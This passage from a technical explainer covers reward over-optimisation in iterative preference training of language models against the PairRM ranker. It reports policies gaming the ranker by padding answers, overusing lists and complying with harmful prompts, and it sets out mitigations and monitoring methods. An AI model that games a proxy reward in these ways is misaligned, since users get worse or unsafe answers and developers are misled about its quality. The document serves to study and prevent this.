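Most of the benefit came in the first round. After that, DPO barely improved and then got worse, IPO got worse each round, and only SPPO kept improving on the length-controlled measure.

DPO's clearest loss was in mathematics, where by the third round it solved about 127 fewer GSM8K problems than the untrained model. Its average on the other five tests rose slightly, from 70.5 to 71.0, so mathematics accounts for the whole fall in the overall average. Wu and colleagues suggest an "alignment tax", meaning that training on preferences can reduce a model's general ability. PairRM's weakness at judging mathematics may have contributed. The policy may also have begun to present its answers differently. GSM8K's usual scoring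 finds the final answer by its format, so a model that answers more conversationally can lose points even if its calculations are no worse.

IPO's answers grew by 57% in one round, from 1,693 to 2,660 characters. Its raw win rate rose in that round while its length-controlled win rate fell, as one would expect if the judge was rewarding length. IPO had held up better than DPO in the earlier experiments on Reddit summaries, which used a fixed set of human comparisons.

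Some of the smaller changes may be noise. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, reran SPPO with its default settings and got length-controlled win rates of 26.36%, 28.38% and 29.17% for the same three rounds, up to 1.6 points higher than the original results. DPO's fall of 1.9 points in round three is only slightly larger than that difference. IPO's fall of 3.7 points and DPO's loss in mathematics are harder to attribute to chance.

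DPO's low score also depends on the settings. Snorkel AI ran three rounds of DPO with the same base model, prompts and ranker, and Wu and colleagues measured its final model at 26.39%, four points above their own DPO run. SPPO therefore leads the best available DPO model by about two points, compared with six over Wu and colleagues' run. Snorkel's model also got worse at mathematics, scoring 36.77% on GSM8K.

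### PairRM's verdict on its own students

Wu and colleagues also had PairRM compare the models' answers directly. For all three losses, it ranked each new round above the one before. It also ranked IPO's final model above SPPO's, although IPO's length-controlled win rate was 20.06% and SPPO's was 28.53%. If one accepts AlpacaEval's judge as the gold standard, this is over-optimisation, because DPO and IPO kept improving by PairRM's rankings while their length-controlled win rates fell. Wu and colleagues believe that IPO exploited a bias towards long answers in PairRM.

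A developer using PairRM to decide when to stop training would never have stopped. This matters because researchers do use PairRM for similar decisions. Wu and colleagues tuned every method by its PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. In *S-SPPO*, a modified version of SPPO, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the same measure to pick which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) would go on to the next round.

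Holding out prompts shows whether the policy has merely memorised its training prompts, but it doesn't solve this problem, because PairRM has the same biases on new prompts as on old ones. If one setting makes answers more accurate and another makes them longer, PairRM may rank the longer answers higher on both sets of prompts.

This selection may also have made DPO and IPO look worse than they are. Wu and colleagues tuned all the methods in the same way for fairness, but when a loss easily lengthens answers, there are more bad settings that a length-biased ranker could favor. Snorkel's better result with DPO fits this explanation. Testing it would require retuning each method with a different judge, which Wu and colleagues don't report doing.

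### Snorkel AI and the length adjustment

Snorkel AI's model ranked third on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard in January 2024, with a raw win rate of 30.22%. With PairRM choosing the best of 16 answers to each instruction, it scored 34.86% and came second, behind GPT-4 Turbo. Its answers averaged 2,736 characters, 63% more than the base model's.

In the model card, Snorkel AI warned that the judge favoured longer answers, that PairRM might do so too, and that this could be one reason for the model's high ranking. By April, the company had stated in *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024) that PairRM also favoured longer responses and that this encouraged the model to write them. The company had asked AlpacaEval's developers to adjust scores for length. The adjustment cut the model's score from 34.9% to 30.0%, and the model dropped to twelfth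 place, partly because newer models had overtaken it.

Those two scores belong to the best-of-16 version. For the model on its own, length control lowered the score from 30.2% to 26.4%. It raised the base model's score from 14.7% to 17.1% because that model's answers were short. Snorkel's training therefore gained 15.5 points on the raw measure and 9.3 points after length control, so about 60% of the improvement remained. The same calculation gives 70% for SPPO's final model and 38% for IPO's.

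### How much of the length came from PairRM

Neither Snorkel AI nor Wu and colleagues report a direct test of PairRM's length bias, such as how often it picks the longer of two equally good answers. The best-of-16 results offer some indirect evidence against a bias toward longer answers.

| Model | Average length, one answer | Average length, PairRM's pick of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral before training | 1,676 | 1,529 |
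| Snorkel's DPO model | 2,736 | 2,616 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 1,855 | 1,901 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 2,163 | 2,174 |

The answers PairRM picked from the untrained model were 9% shorter than average, whereas a ranker with a strong bias toward longer answers should pick longer ones. The exact figure is uncertain because the two columns may involve different sampling settings. Still, whatever length bias PairRM has must be weak or limited to certain kinds of comparison, and training amplified it while selection did not.

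The loss seems to matter as much as the ranker. With PairRM labelling the pairs in both cases, final answers averaged 2,163 characters under SPPO and 2,760 under IPO. When Wu and colleagues made a small change to SPPO, leaving the middle three responses out of the win-rate estimates, the average fell about 9%, to 1,961 characters.

One plausible mechanism is that DPO and IPO sum log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response. A longer response has more tokens through which to widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so training with these losses can push a model towards longer responses even when the ranker only slightly prefers them. "PairRM's length bias" is a fair description of what the developers saw, but it attributes more of the effect to the ranker than the evidence supports.

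### Whether SPPO over-optimised

Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO did not over-optimise against PairRM. In their own results, the length-controlled win rate rose in every round for both Mistral and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On Arena-Hard's 500 questions, Mistral scored 12.6 before training and 18.7, 20.4 and 23.3 after successive rounds. Chen and colleagues later scored the released SPPO models with a different version of AlpacaEval's judge, and the win rates again rose each round. The policy also did not collapse into repeating itself. Tang and colleagues measured the overlap between 16 answers to the same prompt, and it rose only from 0.751 to 0.758 over the three rounds.

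Results were less consistent on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores 80 two-turn conversations out of 10. Mistral fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round, then recovered to 7.49 and 7.59. Wu and colleagues write that they don't know why. Most of the initial fall was in the second turn, which dropped from 7.25 to 6.79. The UltraFeedback prompts are single-turn, so the policy wasn't trained on follow-up questions, although that doesn't explain the recovery. The final gain of 0.08 is too small to mean much.

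The average over the six tests with known answers fell from 66.75 to 66.40 in round three, mostly because of GSM8K. This is weak evidence of harm, because changes of a point or two evidently depend on how one runs the test. Chen and colleagues retested the final Mistral model on GSM8K and found it 1.2 points better than the base model, while *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) lists it as 1.0 point worse.

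The same average is also weak evidence of improvement. About four-fifths of SPPO's final gain over the base model came from TruthfulQA, which shares some prompts with UltraFeedback. On the other five tests, the gain averaged 0.2 points.

#### What best-of-16 can and can't show

Wu and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on best-of-16 sampling. Using PairRM to choose the best of 16 answers raised the final SPPO model's length-controlled win rate from 28.53% to 32.13%. They reason that this selection would no longer help if the policy had learned to exploit PairRM's errors.

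The test shows that PairRM could still tell better answers from worse ones among those the trained policy wrote. But the test can't detect a fault that all 16 answers share. If training has taught the policy to open every answer with three sentences of padding, PairRM can still choose the most accurate one, and the win rate rises even though the padding makes every answer worse.

Best-of-16 raised the length-controlled win rate of Snorkel's model by 3.58 points, almost exactly as much as it raised SPPO's, even though the model's developers say that training against PairRM had made its answers too long. A gain from best-of-16 therefore can't rule out over-optimisation.

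Selecting answers with PairRM still helped after training, but less than before. It added 5.3 points before training, and 3.9, 4.3 and 3.6 points after SPPO's three rounds. The smaller gains could mean that PairRM had become worse at ranking the policy's answers, or that the answers varied less in quality. With one measurement per round, the differences among the trained models are too small to interpret.

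#### Nine rounds of SPPO

Comparing successive rounds is a better test, but it requires more than three rounds. Tang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original SPPO paper, extended their rerun on Mistral to nine rounds.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.36 | 24.04 | 1,802 |
| 2 | 28.38 | 27.43 | 1,909 |
| 3 | 29.17 | 29.75 | 2,051 |
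| 4 | 28.45 | 30.20 | 2,257 |
| 5 | 27.93 | 30.11 | 2,301 |
| 6 | 28.03 | 30.99 | 2,435 |
| 7 | 25.46 | 28.25 | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.94 | 28.26 | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.47 | 28.57 | 3,402 |

The length-controlled win rate peaked in round three, where Wu and colleagues had stopped. By round eight, SPPO had lost about half of its gain over the base model, a decline Tang and colleagues call over-optimisation.

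Length explains the early part of the decline. Between rounds three and six, the raw win rate still rose while the length-controlled one fell, so the judge was favoring longer answers and the adjustment removed that advantage. After round six, the raw win rate also fell. The answers had become worse in some way that the judge's preference for length no longer offset.

Tang and colleagues divided the prompts into three parts and used one part per round, so rounds four to nine must have reused prompts. The decline began just as the new prompts ran out, so ordinary overfitting could have caused some of it. However, they report that adding a penalty for moving away from the original model lessened the decline, which suggests that drift was a large part of the problem.

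SPPO over-optimised against PairRM, but later than DPO and IPO did. Wu and colleagues were right about the models they released, by the measure they emphasised. Their explanation, that SPPO's update has "more robust regularization" built in, is less well supported, because SPPO limits how far the policy moves within a round but nothing in its loss ties the policy to the model that training started from.

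All the evidence that SPPO improved open-ended answers comes from GPT-4 models acting as judges. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation remains the standard, but chose GPT-4 because its judgments are easier to scale and reproduce. Because PairRM learned partly from GPT-4, human raters might have found that quality peaked before round three, or that it improved less.

### SPPO on Llama-3

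For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the benchmarks disagree about whether later rounds helped. Chen and colleagues ran MT-Bench and Arena-Hard on the released models.

| SPPO on Llama-3 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 31.73 | 8.29 | 7.73 | 31.0 |
| Round 2 | 35.15 | 8.33 | 7.61 | 30.1 |
| Round 3 | 38.77 | 8.36 | 7.49 | 29.8 |

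The Arena-Hard score fell by 1.2 points on 500 questions, where the standard error is about two points, so Chen and colleagues' description of the result as a "severe performance collapse" is far too strong. The MT-Bench result is more interesting, because first answers improved slightly while second answers got worse each round. AlpacaEval has only single instructions, so a policy could lose its ability to handle follow-up questions without affecting its win rate there.

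Llama-3's AlpacaEval score rose seven points between rounds one and three of SPPO, but its Arena-Hard score didn't rise with it. If the model had become that much better at answering people, both scores should have risen. The AlpacaEval gain therefore looks less general, though the two benchmarks don't show that SPPO damaged the model.

### Runs that mixed in other models' answers

Two other projects trained policies for three rounds with PairRM and saw milder effects. In *Self-Exploring Language Models*, the policy wrote only one new answer to each UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM ranked it against the dataset's two existing answers, which came from other models, and the best and worst of the three formed the training pair. The paper compared ordinary DPO with SELM, which adds a term to the DPO loss that steers the policy away from its usual answers and towards new ones with high implicit reward.

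Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same arrangement for their method, COPO, in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*. COPO gives the policy a bonus for answers unlike those it has seen, using a small network to estimate how unfamiliar each answer is. Their figures for DPO and SELM are identical to those in the earlier paper, so the two papers share one set of DPO runs. The table gives the starting value, then the results of the three rounds.

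| Policy and method | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, DPO | 15.41 → 20.53, 22.12, 22.19 | 1,752 → 1,598, 1,717, 1,717 | 47.2 → 45.5, 44.9, 43.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, SELM | 15.41 → 20.52, 21.84, 24.25 | 1,752 → 1,624, 1,665, 1,694 | 47.2 → 46.3, 46.2, 43.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, COPO | 15.41 → 26.43, 27.21, 26.91 | 1,752 → 1,633, 1,655, 1,739 | 47.2 → 46.8, 46.7, 47.0 |
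| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 22.92 → 30.89, 33.91, 33.17 | 1,899 → 1,979, 1,939, 1,930 | 76.7 → 78.5, 79.4, 80.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, SELM | 22.92 → 31.09, 33.53, 34.67 | 1,899 → 1,956, 1,919, 1,948 | 76.7 → 78.7, 79.3, 80.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, COPO | 22.92 → 33.68, 34.30, 35.54 | 1,899 → 1,959, 1,939, 1,930 | 76.7 → 79.1, 79.3, 80.2 |

DPO again had most of its effect in the first round or two. There was no jump in response length like IPO's, and no loss in mathematics like the ten points Wu and colleagues saw with DPO. On Llama-3, the GSM8K score even improved.

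The mixed candidates may be the reason. When the policy's own answers all share a habit, the two answers from other models give PairRM something different to compare them with. The policy also sometimes trains directly on one of those two answers. But the starting models and settings also differed from those of Wu and colleagues, and nobody has tested the two arrangements side by side.

COPO dipped by 0.3 points on Zephyr in round three, as response length rose from 1,655 to 1,739 characters. Bai and colleagues attribute the dip to their exploration term, under which a longer answer can count as more novel. The raw win rate rose in the same round, from 22.61% to 23.60%, which supports length as the cause, though a dip this small could also be noise.

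The SELM runs on Zephyr show that PairRM's scores reveal little about lost abilities. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, these scores shifted upwards with each round, including the last, when the model's GSM8K score fell by 2.4 points.

### Biases other than length

Length has received most of the attention because it is easy to count, but Chen and colleagues checked whether PairRM was overconfident about answers that mean nearly the same thing. They used a text encoder to measure how similar SPPO's chosen and rejected responses were in meaning. Even for pairs with a similarity above 0.9 (the maximum is 1), PairRM often gave win rates far from one half. The pattern held with two other encoders.

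SPPO's targets depend on the win rates. At η = 1,000, win rates of 0.7 and 0.3 give targets of +200 and −200, even if the two answers differ only in wording. In that case, the policy learns whatever trivial feature separates them, such as a heading or a cheerful opening line.

The measurement probably overstates the fault. Each pair consists of the best and worst of five responses, so their win rates are extreme by design and would differ somewhat even if PairRM chose at random. Encoders of this kind can also miss a single "not" that reverses an answer's meaning, as Chen and colleagues concede, and PairRM would then be right to be confident.

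Mistral's score also fell sharply on EQ-Bench, a test that Wu and colleagues hadn't run. EQ-Bench asks a model to rate how strongly the characters in a dialogue feel various emotions. *Self-Exploring Language Models* lists the final SPPO version of Mistral at 56.5, compared with 65.9 for the base model. This drop may not mean that the model understands people less well. The answers have to follow a set numerical format, and a single round of ordinary DPO had raised Zephyr's score from 39.1 to 65.2, which looks more like learning the format than learning about emotions. Further DPO with PairRM as the ranker then raised the score for both Zephyr and Llama-3, so training against PairRM doesn't always lower it.

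None of these projects measured PairRM's preference for compliance over refusal, the bias with the most serious consequences. Each round of training could make a policy more likely to comply with any harmful prompts in its data. Snorkel AI warns in its model card that its model has no moderation mechanisms, but doesn't give refusal rates from before or after training. The SPPO models from all three rounds are public, so anyone could measure the change by giving each model the same harmful requests and counting the refusals.

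## Ways to limit over-optimisation, and how well they work

PairRM stayed the same in every round of the DPO and SPPO experiments, while the policies trained against it kept changing. A developer can update the ranker as the policy changes, combine it with other rankers, correct known faults in its scores, or train less against it. The simplest option is to stop training after a round or two, but choosing when to stop requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the ranker.

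### Retraining the ranker

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi simulated four rounds of training, each with a new ranker, or proxy. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. A new proxy learned from these labels, and PPO then trained a policy against it. Most versions of the experiment used eight random seeds, and one used four.

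The best version trained each new proxy on pooled preference data from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original model each time. Its advantage was clearest between about 50 and 200 nats from the original policy. Beyond 200 nats, policies trained against the first-round proxy fell to negative gold scores, while those trained against fourth-round proxies stayed positive. A small gap between proxy and gold scores remained after four rounds.

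Fresh answers help even without more training data. Proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better in round four than in round one. Pooling comparisons across rounds, which gives the proxies up to 4,000 by the last round, helps further.

Restarting mattered because over-optimised policies were hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous policy, training over-optimised again in the second round, and the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies. This version improved steadily, but the worst runs still didn't recover. However, restarting prevents the policy from building on what it learned in earlier rounds.

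These results don't carry over to a loop in which PairRM never changes. Suppose the first round teaches the policy to pad its answers. In the simulation, the gold model marks some of the padded answers down, and the next proxy learns to do the same. In the PairRM loop, PairRM itself produces the new labels, so adding more of them provides no information about its mistakes. Restarting would still stop the policy from drifting further each round, but without a better ranker, each restart would largely repeat the first round on new prompts. Both Snorkel AI and Wu and colleagues instead continued from the previous policy, which was the least robust choice in the simulation.

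Retraining doesn't require trusted labels for every pair. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) keeps updating a small reward model, called a discriminator, while DPO trains the policy. The policy writes two responses to a prompt, the discriminator picks the winner, and DPO trains on the pair. At intervals, the method collects trusted labels for the pairs whose responses the discriminator scored most closely, and uses them to update both models. Choosing pairs at random worked about as well. On four artificial tasks, 1,600 trusted labels at the start and 1,000 to 4,000 more during training were enough to support 16,000 to 64,000 automatic labels.

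Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons, kept it fixed, and tested it on the policy's newest responses throughout training. On most tasks its accuracy fell, at some points to about 50%, no better than guessing. The updated discriminator stayed above chance and sometimes improved. These tasks probably exaggerate the problem for chat, since one of them rewards a policy for using as many of 30 common words as possible in a short passage. In a more realistic test on UltraFeedback prompts, updating the discriminator still helped, but less, and mainly early in training. A run with 500 labels from GPT-4 cost $60 and reached a higher gold reward than the alternatives, though scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 showed no consistent benefit.

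The only direct comparison with PairRM showed no advantage for D2PO. Bai and colleagues replaced PairRM with a D2PO-style discriminator and got length-controlled win rates of 20.10%, 21.95% and 22.03% over three rounds, compared with 20.53%, 22.12% and 22.19% with fixed PairRM. They conclude that an off-the-shelf ranker is more efficient.

That conclusion rests on a weak test. Bai and colleagues list Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy for D2PO, but the PairRM figures are identical to their results for Zephyr-7B. If D2PO ran on Llama-3, it left the model below its starting score of 22.92%, so a mislabelled model seems more likely. They also don't specify where the discriminator's labels came from. The DPO runs with fixed PairRM had barely declined by round three, so there was little over-optimisation for D2PO to prevent.

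Replacing PairRM with a better ranker, also fixed, had a much larger effect in the same paper. With ArmoRM, the win rate on Llama-3 rose from 34.67% to 39.21% for SELM and from 35.54% to 41.78% for COPO. This comparison is better controlled than those between separate studies because the policy and training method stayed the same. Bai and colleagues don't report answer lengths or results by round for these runs, so a better ranker may have raised the peak win rate without preventing an eventual decline.

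### Ensembles

An *ensemble* scores each response with several rankers and combines the results. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine them:

- mean: the average of the scores
- worst case: the lowest score
- variance-penalised: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores

The table applies them to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in their best-of-n experiments.

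| Response | Scores from five rankers | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a good answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| B, overrated by one ranker | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| C, overrated by all five | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The mean wrongly ranks B above A, because one very high score outweighs four ordinary ones. The other two methods rank A above B. All three rank C first, because the rankers agree about it and an ensemble can reveal an error only through disagreement.

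Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a proxy on the same data, changing only the random seed. With 44-million-parameter proxies and 25% of the labels flipped, combining the five scores raised the final gold score of best-of-n by about 75% over the average single proxy. There was no over-optimisation, even with 12,500 samples per prompt, when they used the lowest score or the mean minus a penalty for variance, but there was when they used the mean alone. Under PPO, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single proxy required a weight of 0.2, which also limited the gain in gold score.

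These results are probably too favourable, because random label flips produce errors that differ from one proxy to the next. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences and found a smaller benefit. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch with five different seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and model size. They could then compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

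In best-of-n selection on Reddit summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models, summaries chosen by a single model beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of models fine-tuned with different seeds reached 87.3%, and an ensemble of models pretrained with different seeds reached 90%. How the scores were combined made little difference, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. Separately pretrained reward models disagreed more than their accuracy would suggest. Given 16 responses, two such models picked different ones as the best more than half the time.

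In every ensemble, averaging failed to remove some errors because all the members rewarded them. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were formatted as lists, but after reinforcement learning the share was roughly 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

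*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of rankers grows, their independent errors cancel and the trained policy converges to the one that is best for their average reward. Any bias the rankers share remains in that average.

A developer could train five PairRMs at modest cost, but they would form the weaker kind of ensemble if they all started from the same DeBERTa encoder and learned from the same six datasets. Combining PairRM with a small Skywork model and TinyRM looks more promising, since the three differ in pretraining and training data. Their RewardBench results suggest that the other two would often outvote PairRM when it prefers a compliant response. However, all three might well favour attractive formatting, and this combination is untested.

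Scores from different rankers also need a common scale before they can be combined. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so taking the lowest score from five models is meaningless unless the models share one. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. For ready-made rankers, converting each ranker's scores into win rates over the same five responses and combining those is simpler.

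### Correcting for length

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for length from the ranker's score. Suppose response A scores 1.2 with 2,800 characters and response B scores 1.0 with 1,900. A penalty of 0.05 per 100 characters lowers A's score by 0.45 more than B's, so B now wins by 0.25. This takes no extra training, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and the same penalty won't suit both a recipe and a yes-or-no question. If the penalty is too large, the policy learns to leave out useful detail.

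A more careful approach separates length from quality inside the ranker. Wolf and colleagues mention ODIN, a 2024 method that splits the reward into one part for length and one for content, so that the policy can train on the content part alone. Unlike a fixed penalty, this lets a long answer rank higher when its content justifies the length. ODIN requires retraining the ranker, so it can't be used on PairRM as released.

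Another way to do this is to give the reward model explicit features. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave ten reward models four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how similar it is to the prompt. Without these inputs, none of the models scored above 0.74 on ROC-AUC on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. ROC-AUC measures ranking quality, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. With the extra inputs, the best model, which was built on PairRM's encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, reached 0.84.

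A model that ranks more accurately can still be biased, however. If the labellers liked long answers, a model that can see the length may learn to reproduce that preference more accurately. To remove the bias, a developer would have to give the model the same length value for every response when ranking, much as AlpacaEval sets its length term to zero. Oprea and Bâra also found that single features had weak effects and that combinations mattered more, so correcting for length alone may leave some of the bias in place. Their experiments measure how well the models rank, but not how training on the rankings affects a policy.

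Changing the training loss can help without changing the ranker. If each token becomes 0.01 nats more likely, the total log-probability used in DPO rises by 4 nats for a 400-token response and 6 for a 600-token one. SimPO uses the average per token, which rises by 0.01 in both cases. This removes DPO's incentive to lengthen responses, but not any preference for length in the ranker's labels.

### Calibrating PairRM's win rates

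S-SPPO, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced in June 2026, corrects PairRM's overconfidence about answers that mean nearly the same thing. A small text encoder with 23 million parameters measures the similarity S between the chosen and rejected responses, from 0 to 1. The method then pulls both win rates towards one half:

calibrated win rate = 1/2 + (1 − S) × (win rate − 1/2)

If the win rates are 0.7 and 0.3 and the similarity is 0.9, the calibrated win rates are 0.52 and 0.48. At η = 1,000, SPPO's targets shrink from ±200 to ±20. Calibration doesn't change the winner, so an encoder mistake can weaken a useful training signal but never reverse it.

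S-SPPO also adds a loss term that pushes the policy's internal vectors for the two responses apart. Chen and colleagues worry that a policy trained on many targets near zero could lose the ability to distinguish similar responses.

They trained the same two models as Wu and colleagues, running three rounds for each and using PairRM as the ranker. The table compares their results with those of ordinary SPPO.

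| Benchmark | Policy | SPPO, rounds 1 to 3 | S-SPPO, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Mistral-7B | 24.79, 26.89, 28.53 | 24.28, 28.22, 30.84 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 31.73, 35.15, 38.77 | 31.33, 37.07, 40.95 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral-7B | 7.21, 7.49, 7.59 | 7.55, 7.55, 7.66 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 8.01, 7.97, 7.93 | 8.03, 8.21, 8.22 |
| Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B | 18.7, 20.4, 23.3 | 21.5, 21.8, 23.9 |
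| | Llama-3-8B | 31.0, 30.1, 29.8 | 30.0, 30.6, 31.5 |
| Average length (characters) | Mistral-7B | 1,855, 2,019, 2,163 | 2,039, 2,206, 2,326 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 1,962, 2,021, 2,066 | 2,114, 2,208, 2,287 |

The final length-controlled win rates are a little over two points higher, and Llama-3 no longer declines on MT-Bench or Arena-Hard. Both parts of the method seem to contribute. With a newer version of AlpacaEval's judge, Llama-3 reached 44.79% with SPPO, 46.16% with calibrated win rates alone, 45.20% with the extra loss term alone, and 47.46% with both. A round takes about 66 minutes on eight H100 GPUs with or without the method, and peak memory rises from 67.0 to 72.8 gigabytes.

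Some of the gain may have other causes. Tang and colleagues' rerun of ordinary SPPO on Mistral reached 29.17% in round three, which would cut S-SPPO's lead from 2.3 points to 1.7. The calibration also shrinks most targets, because two answers to the same prompt are usually similar. If the typical similarity were 0.8, the targets would be a fifth of their usual size, as if η were 200. Chen and colleagues don't report a run of SPPO with a smaller η, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from measuring similarity and how much from smaller targets.

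S-SPPO also leaves PairRM's other biases in place. By the third round, its answers are 8% to 11% longer than SPPO's, and on Llama-3 its lead over SPPO falls from 6.7 points to 2.2 after length control. A refusal and a compliant answer differ in meaning, so the calibration would leave most of PairRM's preference for compliance intact. S-SPPO adds little overhead, so it looks worth using with SPPO. But Chen and colleagues stopped after three rounds, and ordinary SPPO's length-controlled win rate on Mistral began to fall only in the fourth, so their results don't show whether S-SPPO prevents that decline.

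### Limiting the pressure

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, whatever the ranker's errors are. It discourages good changes as well as bad ones, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, so a penalty strong enough to stop over-optimisation also blocks some real improvement. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, this happened with a single proxy at a penalty weight of 0.2. A small penalty works well with a better ranker, because there is less over-optimisation to prevent.

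In iterative training, the choice of reference model matters as much as the strength of the penalty. In the earlier idealised example, each round moved the policy 0.5 nats from its current reference, and three rounds left it 4.5 nats from the original model. If the original model remains the reference throughout and the ranker's scores don't change, every round has the same ideal policy, 0.5 nats from the original model, and later rounds only bring the trained policy closer to it. The penalty that lessened SPPO's decline in Tang and colleagues' experiments also kept the original model as the reference.

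Running fewer rounds can limit over-optimisation, and it also saves computation. With PairRM as the ranker, nearly all of DPO's gain on Mistral came in the first round, and SPPO's length-controlled win rate peaked in the third. One or two rounds of DPO, or up to three of SPPO, is a sensible default for policies of this size, although a different ranker or set of prompts could change when performance peaks.

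*Early stopping* means ending training when quality stops improving. Singhal and colleagues found that their discriminator's score was a good signal for when to stop, because it tracked the gold reward. That works only while the discriminator keeps learning from trusted labels. PairRM ranked every new round above the last, including the rounds in which AlpacaEval scores fell. Saving the model from every round also helps, since going back to an earlier copy is much easier than training the faults out of a later one.

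### Monitoring each round

A developer who trains against a fixed ranker needs evidence from outside the training loop. Before training, they can set aside several hundred prompts that resemble what real users will ask. After each round, the new model, the previous one and the original answer these prompts.

A different, stronger model then judges the answers. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges: a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the rankers, and PaLM 2, a general language model that wasn't trained on that data. PaLM 2 detected more over-optimisation. Since PairRM was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings, a judge from another company's family of models is a safer choice than a newer GPT. The judge should compare each pair in both orders, and its version should stay the same throughout the run.

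Simple counts can reveal changes that a judge misses or even rewards. The most useful are average length, the share of answers that contain lists, and the share that are refusals. Eisenstein and colleagues detected the spread of lists with a short text-matching rule. If length and the raw win rate rise while the length-controlled win rate falls, the policy is probably learning to pad its answers. A rise in length alone doesn't prove harm.

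Tasks with checkable answers test abilities that preference training can damage unnoticed. GSM8K would have revealed DPO's loss of almost ten points in mathematics. With 1,319 problems and a score near 42%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so a fall of four points or more between two rounds is unlikely to be chance. The set should also include harmful requests, because PairRM favours compliance, and questions about things that don't exist, because policies trained with another small reward model learned to invent details. For the harmful requests, the developer counts refusals. For the other questions, a good answer is that the thing can't be found.

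People should also compare a sample of answers from each round, without knowing which model wrote which. Their votes are the procedure's only direct measure of human preference, and they can show whether the automatic judge is still reliable.

### How many human comparisons to collect

Suppose people prefer the new model's answers 55% of the time. To distinguish this from an even split, the developer needs enough votes that a true 55% would usually produce a result too high to blame on luck. With the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of votes is

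n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

where p is the true win rate. For p = 0.55, the top of the fraction is 0.980 + 0.419 = 1.399. Dividing by 0.05 gives 27.98, and squaring that gives 783 votes. The developer would conclude that the models differ if the observed win rate were above about 53.5% or below 46.5%.

| True win rate | Votes for an 80% chance of detection | Votes for a 90% chance |
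|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,904 | 6,563 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |

The 783 votes don't include ties, so if people call 20% of the pairs a tie, the developer needs about 980 comparisons. Each vote should be on a different prompt, because eight votes on the same pair of answers provide much less information about the models than eight votes on eight different pairs.

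At the crowdworker rates in AlpacaEval's documentation, 783 comparisons cost about $235 and take eight hours of labour. Labelling all 200,000 pairs in a round of the PairRM recipe would cost $60,000. A developer can therefore almost certainly afford human labels for checking, even if human labels for training are too expensive.

SPPO's nine rounds on Mistral can be used to estimate how many human votes it takes to detect differences between models. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and people agree with AlpacaEval's judge, the length-controlled win rates imply that the first-round model would beat the original about 63% of the time, which around 110 votes would be enough to detect. The third-round model would beat the ninth-round model about 56% of the time, which would take about 540 votes. It would beat the second-round model only 51% of the time, and confirming that lead would take almost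 20,000 votes.

Developers therefore can't identify the exact round in which quality peaks from an affordable sample of human votes. They can detect a large decline, especially if people compare each new model with the best one so far as well as with the one before it. Repeated tests also raise the risk of a false alarm, to about 14% over three independent tests at the 5% level. When the human votes are inconclusive but answers are getting longer and scores on checkable tasks are falling, developers should return to the earlier model, because another round against the same ranker is more likely to worsen the damage than repair it.
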